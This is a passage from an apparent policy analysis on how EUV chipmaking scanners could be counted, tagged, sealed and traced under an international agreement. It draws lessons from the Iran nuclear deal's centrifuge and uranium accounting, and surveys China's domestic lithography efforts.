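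A rough calculation shows how much one machine could contribute. An older EUV model can make about 160 wafer exposures an hour, or some 700,000 a year if it runs half the time. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and holds 60 large AI dies, of which 30 are good, the machine could provide the EUV exposures for about a million good dies a year, compared with Huawei's target of 1.6 million for 2026. A stolen machine without ASML's support would probably do much worse, but even then an error of 0.3% in the list could be important.

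Seals would be most useful for the retired machines. Engineers have to open a working scanner for repairs, so a seal on its casing would need constant replacement, but a seal on a crate of old optics can stay in place for years. Parts of the 26 machines may now be spread among working scanners, so inspectors would need to trace the main modules from those 26 and seal any that are in storage.

Finally, inspectors would compare ASML's list with records that ASML does not control. Each customer keeps a register of expensive equipment, along with delivery papers and insurance records, and the Dutch government has export licences. If ASML listed 60 machines at one company and that company's books showed 59, someone would have to explain the difference.

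Outsiders can do only a small part of this work. ASML's annual reports show 145 EUV sales from 2023 to 2025, which leaves a plausible 195 of the 340 for all earlier years and the first months of 2026. Because the number of machines sold can differ from the number made, this comparison could reveal a large error but not a single missing scanner.

### Parts and copies

If inspectors did all this and found every one of the 340 machines, they would have shown that no ASML scanner was missing. Some of the American suspicions would remain, because the officials made more than one claim.

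| Suspicion | Would a verified list of ASML's machines settle it? | What else inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| One of ASML's EUV machines is in China | Yes | Nothing, if they have seen every machine |
| Someone has sent EUV parts or related equipment to China | No | Records of parts from ASML, its suppliers and its customers |
| Someone in China has built an EUV machine | No | Access to sites in China |

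Reports differed on what the allegation covered. The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML’s top chip tools is in China* refers to a machine "or parts of one". The Dutch civil servant's note refers more broadly to EUV "technology" that needs a licence. Tom's Hardware reports that the exports the officials alleged included specialised systems for transporting EUV machines.

A list of whole machines cannot rule out shipments of parts, because ASML sends out spares every day. Suppose the optics supplier had made 352 sets of EUV projection optics, of which 340 went into machines and ten were in stock as spares. Two sets would be missing, but all 340 scanners on the list would be accounted for. ASML told The Economist that its engineers handle the components it ships to customers' factories. That should make it harder for a customer to divert spares, but ASML's engineers do not handle parts that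 a supplier secretly sells to someone else.

ASML's denial is also limited if read literally. It covers only what ASML itself shipped, which leaves out suppliers and dealers. It covers only parts "specially designed to be used in" an EUV machine, which leaves out parts that EUV and DUV scanners share. It arguably leaves out a transport frame too, which carries the scanner but isn't used in it. The officials and ASML could therefore both be telling the truth about the same shipment. This isn't evidence that ASML chose its words to hide anything, and Gore-Langton writes that the company also makes a broader denial, that it exported any EUV-related equipment.

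The Dutch licensing rules leave a similar gap. The foreign ministry told Shah and colleagues that a licence is necessary for all items that "explicitly fall under these rules". A general-purpose part that is not on any control list could leave the country legally, and its exporter might have no reason to record that it would end up in an EUV machine.

ASML's list also could not rule out a machine that someone else had built. The title of ASML's presentation accurately refers only to "any ASML EUV System". In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen. If American intelligence had picked up signs of an EUV machine in China, it might have been this one. The intelligence would then be sound and ASML's list complete, but it would be wrong to infer that ASML had lost a scanner. Nothing on the public record shows that this happened.

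### Evidence that ASML could not examine

The officials may have had good reason to withhold their evidence, so their silence isn't a sign that they had none. Releasing a photograph or an intercepted message can reveal who took the photograph or which phone was tapped, and a source inside a Chinese laboratory could go to prison.

But the silence left ASML with nothing specific to answer. The Economist reports that the company had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had aired suspicions about EUV machines in China before, also without producing evidence. An accuser who never has to give details can easily repeat a claim, while the accused company can only keep saying that its machines are elsewhere.

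The Iran deal's procedure for undeclared sites dealt with this problem by requiring the IAEA to give Iran written reasons for any access request, along with relevant information. Written reasons would have helped in the ASML case, even without the underlying intelligence, because they would have committed officials to a specific claim. If officials had written that a particular transport frame went to Shanghai in a particular month, ASML could have looked up the shipment and tried to explain it. If they had named a building, the question would have been what was inside it, and the list of 340 machines would have been irrelevant.

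Under a rule like this, naming the building might expose a source if only a few people knew about the machine. In Iran's case, governments could take their intelligence to the IAEA, which would decide whether it justified a request before approaching Iran. No agency has that role for scanners. Lutnick could tell ASML in private, and his colleagues could talk to the press, but neither step put the evidence before anyone with the duty to assess it and the power to inspect.

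The Iran procedure also sent the request to the state that controlled the suspected site, whereas Lutnick took his concern to the seller, ASML. ASML could open its own records, but it had no right to search a Chinese laboratory for a machine, and China had not agreed to let anyone else do so. Even a perfectly documented accusation would therefore not have led to an inspection.

If China had accepted such a procedure, it would have worked well for a complete EUV scanner. The 24 days in the Iran deal might be enough to empty a rotor workshop, but dismantling 180 tonnes of precision equipment in that time would be far harder, particularly under satellite observation and without ASML's installers. The procedure would work less well for components, because a few crates of mirrors could be removed in an afternoon.

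## What can a count prove when the machine itself is the controlled item?

If inspectors had visited all 340 of ASML's EUV machines in the summer of 2026, they would have known where each one was, but not what the working ones were printing. In Iran, the IAEA depended less on its count of machines because it also kept accounts of the uranium.

### Two records in Iran

The IAEA (2014) wrote that nuclear material accountancy would "remain at the core" of its safeguards, and the JCPOA's uranium clauses fit that pattern. According to the EEAS text, inspectors could check for 25 years that all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate went to a declared conversion plant. That was five years longer than the count of rotor tubes. For 15 years Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, and it had to sell any surplus abroad or dilute it to natural uranium.

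The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that the 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz could produce 1,400 to 2,000 kg of low-enriched uranium a year. At that rate Iran would have reached the 300 kg limit in two or three months. The deal limited how fast Iran could enrich by capping its centrifuges, and it separately capped the amount of enriched uranium Iran could keep.

A secret enrichment plant would also have needed uranium. Making one weapon's worth of 90% enriched uranium takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, if 0.3% U-235 is left in the waste. Iran could have diverted that from its declared supply, leaving a shortfall in the accounts, or mined or bought it in secret. In *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program*, Nephew writes that a covert plant would need hidden uranium, a hidden conversion plant, hidden centrifuge production and a place to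 run the machines. Inspectors or intelligence agencies might notice any of these. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, President Obama made the same argument in July 2015, saying that if inspectors count uranium from the mine onwards, they will see when some goes missing.

In *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, Acton (2015) agrees that secret purchases of uranium or centrifuge parts would have given inspectors more chances to catch Iran. But he warns that small hidden plants are hard to find and that success is never guaranteed.

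The machines were controlled items in Iran too, and an extra centrifuge at Natanz would have been a breach even if it had never been used with uranium. The deal allowed no nuclear material at Fordow, so inspectors there had no uranium stock to weigh and relied more on counting machines. But the EEAS text still required the IAEA to set a baseline for the uranium left over from earlier enrichment, so that inspectors could recognise any new material.

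An agreement that capped lithography scanners would copy the Iran deal's limit on machines without the uranium accounting that supported it. A country that hid a scanner would have to deceive inspectors only about the scanner itself, unless the agreement also tracked wafers or chips.

### Four claims behind a count

When a government says that inspectors have "verified" a country's scanners, it could mean several things, and a count supports only some of them.

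| Claim | Does a count support it? | What else inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| The declared machines exist | Yes | Nothing |
| They are where they should be | Yes, on the day of the visit | Seals, cameras or a data link between visits |
| No others exist | No | Makers' records, intelligence, access to undeclared sites |
| Their owners use them only as permitted | No | Records of wafers and chips |

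A scanner's existence and location are easier to verify than a centrifuge's were, because nobody can move a scanner quickly. A chipmaker may still object to listing all its machines by factory, because competitors could learn a lot about its plans from the list. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, faced a similar problem with tanks. They suggested that a neutral party could hold the secret list and answer only yes or no when an inspector asked whether a particular tank was allowed in a particular zone. An inspector at a factory could likewise read a scanner's serial number and ask whether that scanner was allowed there.

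Proving that no other machines exist is much harder. Fetter and Garwin proposed giving a country one tag to attach to each weapon it is allowed. A numerical limit then becomes a ban on untagged items, so finding a single untagged missile proves a violation. Without tags, an inspector who finds 30 missiles at one base in January and 40 at another in June cannot tell whether the total is too high, because some missiles may have been counted twice.

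Tags would help track scanners in countries that are allowed to own some, but they are unnecessary where none are allowed, because any sighting there proves a violation. Dutch export rules bar EUV machines from China, so one clear photograph of a running ASML EUV machine there would have settled the 2026 dispute.

Inspectors still have to find the untagged machine. Fetter and Garwin give an example in which 100 illegal missiles are spread over a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of spotting each missile there. Eight inspections over two years then have about an 80% chance of finding at least one missile. If only one missile were hidden, the chance would be 1.6%. A scanner is the size of a bus, but even if inspectors were certain to recognise it, eight searches that each covered 1% of the possible buildings would have only an 8% chance of finding it.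 Random searches can expose large-scale cheating, but inspectors would need a tip to find a single scanner.

The nuclear record supports this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the older IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system with the Additional Protocol, and Baker finds no known major failure where it is in force. Inspectors rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to look for secret sites. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) revisits tagging for nuclear warheads and still finds "no silver bullet" for showing that a country has no hidden warheads.

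Inspectors who got a tip about a scanner would have less evidence to look for than they had in Iran, because a scanner leaves nothing like the uranium traces found at Kalaye. If someone had moved the scanner before they arrived, inspectors might find an empty clean room with a reinforced floor, and tin and silicon on a swab would prove very little.

Tags make a hidden scanner less useful. Fetter and Garwin argue that a cheater who cannot mix illegal weapons with legal ones has to build a separate secret system to store, test and repair the illegal ones. An extra scanner would be most useful in a declared factory, which already has the etching tools, masks, gases and trained staff, but an inspector there could notice the missing tag. To avoid that risk, the owner would have to build a second factory around the scanner and keep that secret too.

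A count of scanners does not show whether their owners use them as permitted. In Iran, the IAEA could put instruments on the pipework to measure enrichment while the plant ran. The deal also required Iran to weld the outlet pipes of its IR-6 and IR-8 test cascades so that the enriched and depleted streams mixed again. Iran could then test the machines without collecting any product. A scanner has no single outlet where an instrument could distinguish an AI chip from a phone chip.

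### What one missing scanner could make

The number of wafers one EUV scanner can process in a year is

wafers per year = wafers per hour × 8,760 × share of time in use / EUV exposures per wafer

The NXE:3600D, a common older scanner model, exposes 160 wafers an hour. *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024), a presentation by ASML's finance chief, gives 19 to 21 EUV exposures for an advanced logic wafer in 2025. If the scanner runs 80% of the time and each wafer needs 20 exposures, it can process about 56,000 wafers a year.

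The 80% figure is probably too high for an average day. At that rate, the NXE:3600D would make about 3,070 exposures a day, but *EUV Industrialization*, an ASML presentation (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), shows that the best single day for any EUV scanner up to early 2023 was only a little over 3,000. SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, reported in 2022 that the NXE:3600D was available for work about 93% of the time. However, an available scanner may be waiting for wafers, and some layers need more light and so take longer than the specification assumes.

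The average was far lower. Maas and colleagues' figures imply that the fleet made about 52 million exposures in 2022. An average of around 150 machines were in the field that year, so each made roughly 350,000 exposures, enough for 17,500 wafers. Newer machines can do much more, and most of the standard EUV scanners ASML sold in 2025 were the faster NXE:3800E, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

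The last column below assumes, as in the earlier estimate for a stolen machine, that each wafer yields 30 good AI dies.

| Case | Exposures per year | Wafers per year | Good AI dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet average in 2022 | 350,000 | 17,500 | about 0.5 million |
| 160 wafers an hour, 80% use | 1.12 million | 56,000 | about 1.7 million |
| 220 wafers an hour, 80% use | 1.54 million | 77,000 | about 2.3 million |

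So 56,000 wafers is closer to the older model's maximum annual output than to its typical output. A hidden machine without ASML's support might not even reach the 2022 average. Finishing the wafers would also require DUV scanners and the rest of a factory.

One EUV scanner is 0.3% of the 314 that ASML listed as working, while one centrifuge is 0.02% of the 5,060 at Natanz. The gap is wider if we also compare what the machines can make.

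| | IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz | EUV scanners worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Declared machines | 5,060 | 314 |
| One machine as a share | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Yearly output of one machine | 0.3–0.4 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride | 17,500–56,000 wafers |
| A 1% error in the count | 51 machines | 3 machines |
| What those machines could make | One weapon's worth of uranium in about 130 years | 1.6–5 million AI dies a year |

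Inspectors at Natanz could have lost track of 50 IR-1 centrifuges without much danger. But if three EUV scanners went missing and ran only at the 2022 average, they could do the EUV exposures for as many AI dies as Huawei plans to make in 2026.

The tolerable error in the count depends on how much hidden production the parties could accept. The IAEA uses a 25 kg yardstick for uranium, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI chips. If the parties decided that a million undeclared dies a year would be serious, two missing scanners at the 2022 average would exceed the limit, and so would a single one running 80% of the time. If they set the limit at ten million, they could tolerate five missing scanners, even if each ran 80% of the time. The danger also depends on who has the missing machine, because one extra scanner would matter very little to a country with 100 and a great deal to a country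 with none.

For any fairly strict limit, then, the count of EUV scanners has to be exact. Inspectors can achieve this because they can visit every scanner, but any clerical error will raise an alarm. Fetter and Garwin warn that false alarms wear down trust between the parties and can provide cover for real cheating. A discrepancy over a scanner should at least be easier to resolve than one over a shattered rotor tube, because the owner can show an inspector the machine.

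### From scanners to AI chips

Suppose an agreement allows a country 20 EUV scanners and, separately, two million AI dies a year. Inspectors visit every declared factory and find 20 scanners, so the country has kept to its cap on machines at those sites. At the 2022 average, those machines could have made anywhere from zero to about 10 million AI dies, so the inspectors can't tell from the count whether the country has kept to its limit on dies.

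A count of machines could enforce the chip limit only if the country had too few scanners to exceed it, even if they made nothing but the restricted chips. With the older model running 80% of the time, the country could have only one. It would then have almost no EUV capacity left for phones, laptops or memory.

The number of wafers a scanner can process also depends on the type of chip. According to Dassen, a DRAM memory wafer needed about five EUV exposures in 2025, compared with about 20 for advanced logic. The scanner that can process 56,000 logic wafers a year could therefore process 224,000 memory wafers instead. Dassen expects advanced logic designs to need 25 to 30 exposures per wafer by 2030, which would cut the same scanner's output to between 37,000 and 45,000 logic wafers a year.

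To verify a limit on chips, inspectors would have to count chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose inspections of chip factories to establish how many chips they make. Combined with the scanners' own logs, this could provide the missing second record:

unexplained exposures = exposures logged − (logic wafers × 20) − (memory wafers × 5)

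Suppose ten scanners log 3.5 million exposures in a year, and the factory declares 100,000 logic wafers and 200,000 memory wafers. Those wafers account for 3 million exposures. The factory would have to explain the other 500,000, which would be enough for 25,000 more logic wafers, or 750,000 AI dies.

Some of the extra exposures would be innocent, because factories run test wafers and repeat faulty exposures. The number of exposures per wafer is also uncertain. If the true figure for logic is 21 instead of 20, the declared wafers account for another 100,000 exposures, equal to the EUV work for 150,000 dies. Counting scanners avoids measurement error, but balancing exposures against declared wafers does not. The error is about 3% of the total, compared with the 0.2% or so that the IAEA expects at an enrichment plant. Inspectors could reduce the error by examining each chip design, but companies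 guard those designs closely.

The two records would also be less independent than those in Iran, where inspectors could weigh the uranium themselves. A scanner's log comes from software that ASML wrote and the owner runs. Inspectors would want to put their own sealed counter on the light source, or at least compare the log with the data ASML receives.

The balance would not reveal a hidden scanner in a hidden factory, because neither its exposures nor its wafers would appear in the declared figures. Inspectors could look for a secret enrichment plant by checking for missing uranium at the mine. The closest equivalent for chips is the supply of blank wafers, but Dassen's presentation puts world demand in 2025 at 11.2 million wafers a month. A hidden scanner processing 56,000 wafers a year would use about 4,700 a month, or 0.04% of the total. That is probably too little to detect, even with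 an unusually good account of the world's blank wafers.

Inspectors have a better chance after the chips are finished, because large numbers of AI chips have to go into data centres that use a lot of power and give off considerable heat. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for undeclared data centres with infrared images and electricity records. Inside a declared one, inspectors could compare serial numbers with the factories' production lists, much as they would look for an untagged missile. A batch of chips that no declared factory had made would point to a hidden scanner or to false factory records. A country with a hidden scanner would therefore have to hide the chips it made as well, and Iran was in a similar position with centrifuges and uranium.

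### Storing idle scanners under seal

A country with more scanners than an agreement allowed could lock away the surplus, as Iran did with its centrifuges. Inspectors can show that a sealed scanner with its power disconnected has printed nothing, but they cannot easily show that a running one is used only for permitted chips.

The evidence would depend on how well inspectors examined the machine before sealing it, since an intact seal around a scanner with no projection optics proves little. Maintenance could also require breaking the seal every time an engineer visits. For missiles in canisters, Fetter and Garwin describe a mesh woven from a single optical fibre. Technicians can reach small parts through the mesh, but nobody can take the missile out without cutting the fibre and interrupting the light inside. A similar mesh around a scanner could allow minor servicing while keeping the optics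 in place.

An electricity meter would be a cheap second check. TSMC says it has cut the momentary power use of its EUV machines by 44% by matching it to production demand. An idle scanner therefore gives a different meter reading from a working one, and a disconnected scanner should draw no power.

How quickly a scanner could return to use depends mostly on whether it has been moved. A scanner that stayed connected to its factory's cooling, gas and vacuum systems might be working again within days or weeks. One in a warehouse would take much longer, and its owner would need ASML's help to reinstall it. The Dutch government could forbid ASML from helping, whereas Iran could reinstall its centrifuges alone.

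Even after a restart, an advanced wafer would usually spend around three months in the factory, though the owner could shorten this by preparing wafers on other tools beforehand. If a country had sealed 40 scanners and restarted them all at the 2022 average, it could eventually make about 1.75 million more AI dies a month. Other governments would know as soon as inspectors reported the broken seals, and would have perhaps three or four months to respond before the extra chips arrived in quantity.

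Whether long disuse would damage the machines is less certain. TSMC's power saving shows that EUV scanners can routinely idle for short periods and restart. They also survive being shut down, crated and flown across the world, and ASML has reconditioned DUV machines that were decades old. But none of this shows how an EUV scanner would work after five years of disuse. Its mirrors have to stay extremely clean, and its lasers, pumps and seals may age even when unused. An owner would probably insist on keeping the machine under vacuum or clean gas, with some power and regular checks. That would protect the scanner, but it would also shorten the time needed to restart it and make the meter reading harder to interpret.

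The parties could gain more warning time by removing an essential module from each stored scanner and keeping it in another country. The JCPOA let Iran send its surplus uranium abroad in the same way, but the surplus centrifuges stayed at Natanz. Owners would resist, since a damaged or withheld module could make a very expensive machine worthless.

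## Which scanner parts would have to be watched, and could undeclared scanners be built?

The best module to remove from a stored scanner is also the best one to track in a working scanner. Choosing which centrifuge parts to track was easy because rotor tubes and bellows are hard to make and have few other uses, and Iran could not assemble its main models without them. A scanner has many more candidate parts. An EUV machine has about 700,000 parts, including those inside its subsystems, from about 5,000 suppliers (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026, *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*). ASML reportedly makes only 15% of the machine itself (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

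Nobody could number all of those parts, so a register would have to pick a few modules. Four stand out.

| Part | What it does | Makers | Number in a standard EUV scanner | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection optics | Shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer | Carl Zeiss SMT | One set of six mirrors | None for the EUV set |
| Plasma source | Turns tin droplets into EUV light | Cymer, with VDL | One | Very few |
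| Drive laser | Fires at the droplets | Trumpf | One | Similar lasers cut metal |
| Wafer stages | Carry and position the wafer | ASML and its suppliers | Two | Similar stages in DUV scanners |

### What each part does and who makes it

Zeiss SMT, a subsidiary of the German optics company Carl Zeiss, makes its EUV mirrors only for ASML, which owns 24.9% of Zeiss SMT. Each mirror takes months to produce. Gilli and colleagues write that if a mirror were as large as Germany, its surface could deviate by only a tenth of a millimetre. To reach this precision, opticians polish a blank, remove the last errors with an ion beam and coat the surface with dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. They check the shape with an interferometer, which uses light waves to compare the mirror with a reference.

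Polishing, ion-beam and coating machines also make optics for telescopes and satellites. The measuring equipment is more specific, because its reference has to match the shape of one particular mirror. It is the closest equivalent in scanner production to the centrifuge mandrel, which fits only one diameter of rotor tube.

According to Arena Magazine's *Stealing Like a State*, the light source uses a carbon-dioxide laser built by the German firm Trumpf and a plasma generator developed by Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. VerWey lists a Dutch firm, VDL, as the supplier of the vessel around the plasma. Parts close to the tin wear out or get dirty, so engineers regularly replace the collector (the large mirror that gathers the light) and the device that ejects the tin droplets. Some of these replaceable parts are always outside any scanner, in storage or on their way to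 repair, so the vessel would be a better part to number.

The stages have to place a wafer to within a few nanometres while moving it very fast. ASML's machines have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while printing another. VerWey names VDL and ASML-owned Berliner Glas as suppliers of wafer handling. The tools these suppliers use are mostly high-precision versions of ordinary workshop machines, so inspectors would learn little from finding one.

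There seems to be no public account of how these companies number their modules. But ASML takes back used parts, repairs them and fits them to other machines, which would be very hard without a record of each part.

### How they compare with rotors

The projection optics are the scanner part most like a centrifuge rotor, and there are few of them to track. The 48 EUV machines that ASML sold in 2025 needed about 290 projection mirrors, if each had the standard six, and the 340 it had made by mid-2026 needed about 2,000. By comparison, the IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz alone held some 20,000 rotor tubes. One team of inspectors at Zeiss SMT could follow every EUV mirror from unfinished blank to packed crate.

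ASML's contracts would help inspectors. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML bars its core suppliers from providing EUV components to anyone else. Zeiss SMT's books should therefore show only one customer for EUV optics, and any delivery elsewhere would need an explanation.

The light source is a weaker choice because EUV light can be made without tin droplets and a big laser. Some sources produce the tin plasma mainly with an electric discharge, so they do not need Trumpf's laser. ASML delivered one scanner of that kind, to Imec in 2011, and TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* judges that China has now developed a version of the same technology that is 20 times less powerful than the modern one. Tsinghua University is working on a source that uses a particle accelerator, a ring with a circumference of 100 to 150 metres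 according to Tom's Hardware, or about 30 to 50 metres across. Inspectors with a list of Cymer vessels and Trumpf lasers would miss both kinds of source, though the accelerator would need a conspicuous building.

Any scanner that projects an EUV image needs the mirrors, whatever its light source. X-ray lithography could avoid even the mirrors by holding the mask very close to the wafer. IBM and the Japanese company NTT tried this in the 1980s and later gave up because they could not solve problems with the masks, VerWey writes. The start-up Substrate is now trying to build X-ray lithography machines.

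For immersion scanners, the best part to list is again the optics, a tall stack of lenses. The light comes from an excimer laser, which has a wider market. Cymer and a Japanese rival, Gigaphoton, both make these lasers, and ASML, Nikon and Canon all use them in their machines.

Scanner parts compare worst with centrifuge rotors on geography. Iran made its rotors in a few workshops in one country, so one government's declaration covered all of them. To follow the four modules in the table, inspectors would need access to private companies in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and in Japan if the register covered immersion scanners. None of those governments has agreed to such access. They regulate exports instead, and parts got little attention there too. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* pointed out that when the United States, Japan and the Netherlands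 first agreed to restrict immersion scanners in early 2023, the deal left out components. Zeiss was still expanding in China through joint ventures at the time.

### Parts from old machines

A list of new modules leaving the factory would also miss the trade in old ones. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that the builders of the Chinese EUV prototype salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others, originally from ASML's suppliers, on second-hand markets. Intermediary companies sometimes hid the real buyer. Two sources said the machine also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

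Some old chipmaking equipment is sold openly. International banks regularly auction it, and Reuters found older ASML lithography machines for sale on Alibaba's auction site as recently as October 2025. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. Each works with a camera over the desk and earns a bonus for reassembling a part successfully.

Tom's Hardware briefly mentions a second reported prototype, built around a Cymer light source that someone intercepted on its way elsewhere, and says it has produced no chips either. The evidence for this machine is much thinner than that for the Reuters account. If the report is true, one intercepted light source mattered more than its share of the parts list suggests.

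A register that numbers the main modules as well as the machines could deal with some of this. If a Chinese chipmaker sold five retired immersion scanners at auction, the buyer would have to show inspectors the five lenses, five lasers and ten stages, or prove that it had destroyed them.

Parts that had already come loose before the baseline, like those in the prototype, would be on the list only if China declared them.

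In the American Enterprise Institute report *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres consider whether China could smuggle in a whole machine in pieces. They call this a real risk and want export controls on vital components, but they would control complete machines first because assembling one from parts is much harder than buying one whole.

Gilli and colleagues develop that argument more fully. Each module in a scanner produces heat, vibration or contamination that can disturb the others, and ASML learned how to balance them through decades of failures and repairs. Much of that knowledge is in the heads of people at many different companies. An engineer who takes apart a mirror assembly can learn how it fits together but not how to keep it stable for months beside a powerful laser. If Gilli and colleagues are right, salvaged parts can support a few experimental machines, but a production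 line needs its own suppliers. Their case is weakest on recruitment. People close to the Chinese project told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers, so hiring evidently does transfer some of the knowledge.

### China's own EUV machine

The prototype was complete in early 2025 and fills almost a whole factory floor in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Its builders first tried to match the size of ASML's machine, failed, and made theirs many times larger to get more power. By December 2025 it was generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics, because the team could not obtain mirrors like Zeiss's. A state institute in Changchun supplied an alternative that still needed a lot of work.

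The dates that people give for Chinese scanners differ partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Achievement | Source of the estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the EUV prototype | Chinese government's goal | 2028 |
| Working chips from the EUV prototype | People close to the project | 2030 |
| Entirely Chinese DUV machines and a pre-commercial EUV one | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | 2030 |
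| Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese immersion scanners | AI Futures Project | 2032–2038 |
| Large-scale 5 nm production on Chinese EUV scanners | AI Futures Project | 2037–2044 |

AI Futures Project gets its dates by assuming that China will need as long as the pioneers did. The industry took 23 years to get from the first EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. Counting 23 years from 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, gives 2038, and counting from Huawei's serious involvement in 2021 gives 2044. A second method starts from the prototype, which resembles ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008. Those tools came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm production, so adding the same interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

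This is a sensible starting point, but it relies on one company's history. AI Futures Project gives several reasons China could be faster. China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip dead ends such as ASML's early attempt to use xenon instead of tin. It also has state money and know-how gained through theft or recruitment. AI can help with design and simulation, though the forecasters are very uncertain how much. But Chinese suppliers have less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf had when they began.

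The large-scale dates are probably later than the ones that matter for an agreement on scanners, because a government that wants a hidden supply of AI chips doesn't need its machines to make money, as a commercial chipmaker does. It can accept slow machines and poor yields, as SMIC already does with immersion scanners and as Iran did for years with the IR-1.

A very weak machine would pose little threat. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed 90% Chinese content. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. The company's product page lists more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser and over 100 hours of continuous operation, but EconoTimes, in *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), could not confirm that this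 was the model on display. ASML's production machines use sources of about 250 watts or more.

A scanner that had a seventeenth of the light but otherwise matched ASML's 2022 fleet could expose about 1,000 advanced wafers a year, enough for some 30,000 AI dies. Huawei would need around 50 such machines to reach its target for 2026. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was similarly cautious about the Chinese announcements that month.

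### Immersion scanners from Shanghai

Immersion scanners are the more immediate problem. In July 2026, Reuters identified Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the company behind a new Chinese model (the story also ran in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five.

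Reuters' source called this mass production, but also said that the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. Gilli and colleagues reject the term "mass production" because five machines spread over several customers are still development models. Analysts at JP Morgan likewise distinguished a handful of tools from high-volume manufacturing.

The AI Futures Project forecast predates this news but is compatible with it. The forecasters assumed a Chinese 28 nm-class machine, comparable to what ASML had in 2007, and regular production from 2027. They argue that announcements matter much less than whether chipmakers run real wafers through the machines. Deliveries to SMIC would be a first step towards that. Fedasiuk and Torres write that SMIC has already tried using a tool designed for 28 nm chips to make 7 nm ones, through multiple patterning.

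Even a small number of these machines could matter. Aishengna would have made about 25 by the end of 2027. About 22 could handle the lithography for all 1.6 million dies in Huawei's 2026 target if each did a quarter of the work of an ASML immersion scanner at full speed and they were precise enough for repeated patterning, but it is doubtful that they would be that precise.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older state-backed maker, has a weaker record, with steady sales only of i-line scanners. A KrF model brought in about $50 million before SMEE dropped it, and a 90 nm machine from 2011 never found a market. In November 2026 SMEE said it now gets over 90% of the key components in its front-end systems from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That figure suggests that inspectors who monitored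 only foreign suppliers would see less of each new Chinese machine, though it does not show that SMEE can build an immersion scanner.

### Why ASML's records would not reveal a second maker

If Aishengna builds a scanner and SMIC buys it, China's capacity grows, but ASML's deliveries and the number of ASML machines in China stay the same. An account based on ASML's records would still balance. Adding Nikon and Canon to the account would not reveal the new scanner, and neither would sealing every ASML machine in the world.

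Supplier records are useful as long as the second maker depends on those suppliers. If the Shenzhen team has to buy a Zeiss mirror or a Nikon lens, the seller's records might show the purchase. Once the mirrors come from Changchun and the light source from Shanghai, German and American companies have nothing to report.

Tracking materials could help inspectors find an undeclared scanner after it has been built. EUV scanners need a specific kind of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, which comes mainly from a few Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical. Their masks are made from nearly flawless blanks, which only two or three firms produce, and Lasertec, a Japanese company, has a near-monopoly on the tools that inspect those masks with EUV light. A Chinese factory with a secret EUV line would probably want all of these. In Iran, carbon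 fibre gave inspectors a similar check on the number of rotors.

AI Futures Project says Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV photoresist. Even in resists for older KrF and ArF scanners, they have less than 1% of the market. So a large EUV line without foreign resist looks unlikely for some years. But a prototype uses very little resist, and an order for a few bottles could pass through a university laboratory or one of the intermediaries that already buy parts. Tracking resist purchases would hardly help to detect undeclared immersion scanners, because China legally runs hundreds of immersion scanners and buys resist for them every month.

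### What the Iran model would require in China

Iran had to declare its rotors and the tools that shaped them. Under an equivalent rule for scanners, China would have to declare every place that assembles them or makes their main modules, along with the equipment there. Public reports already supply a partial list. Besides Aishengna and SMEE, it would include Yuliangsheng (which shares an address with Aishengna and whose team has joined Aishengna), the Shenzhen laboratory, the optics institutes in Changchun and Shanghai, and light-source firms such as Langdao.

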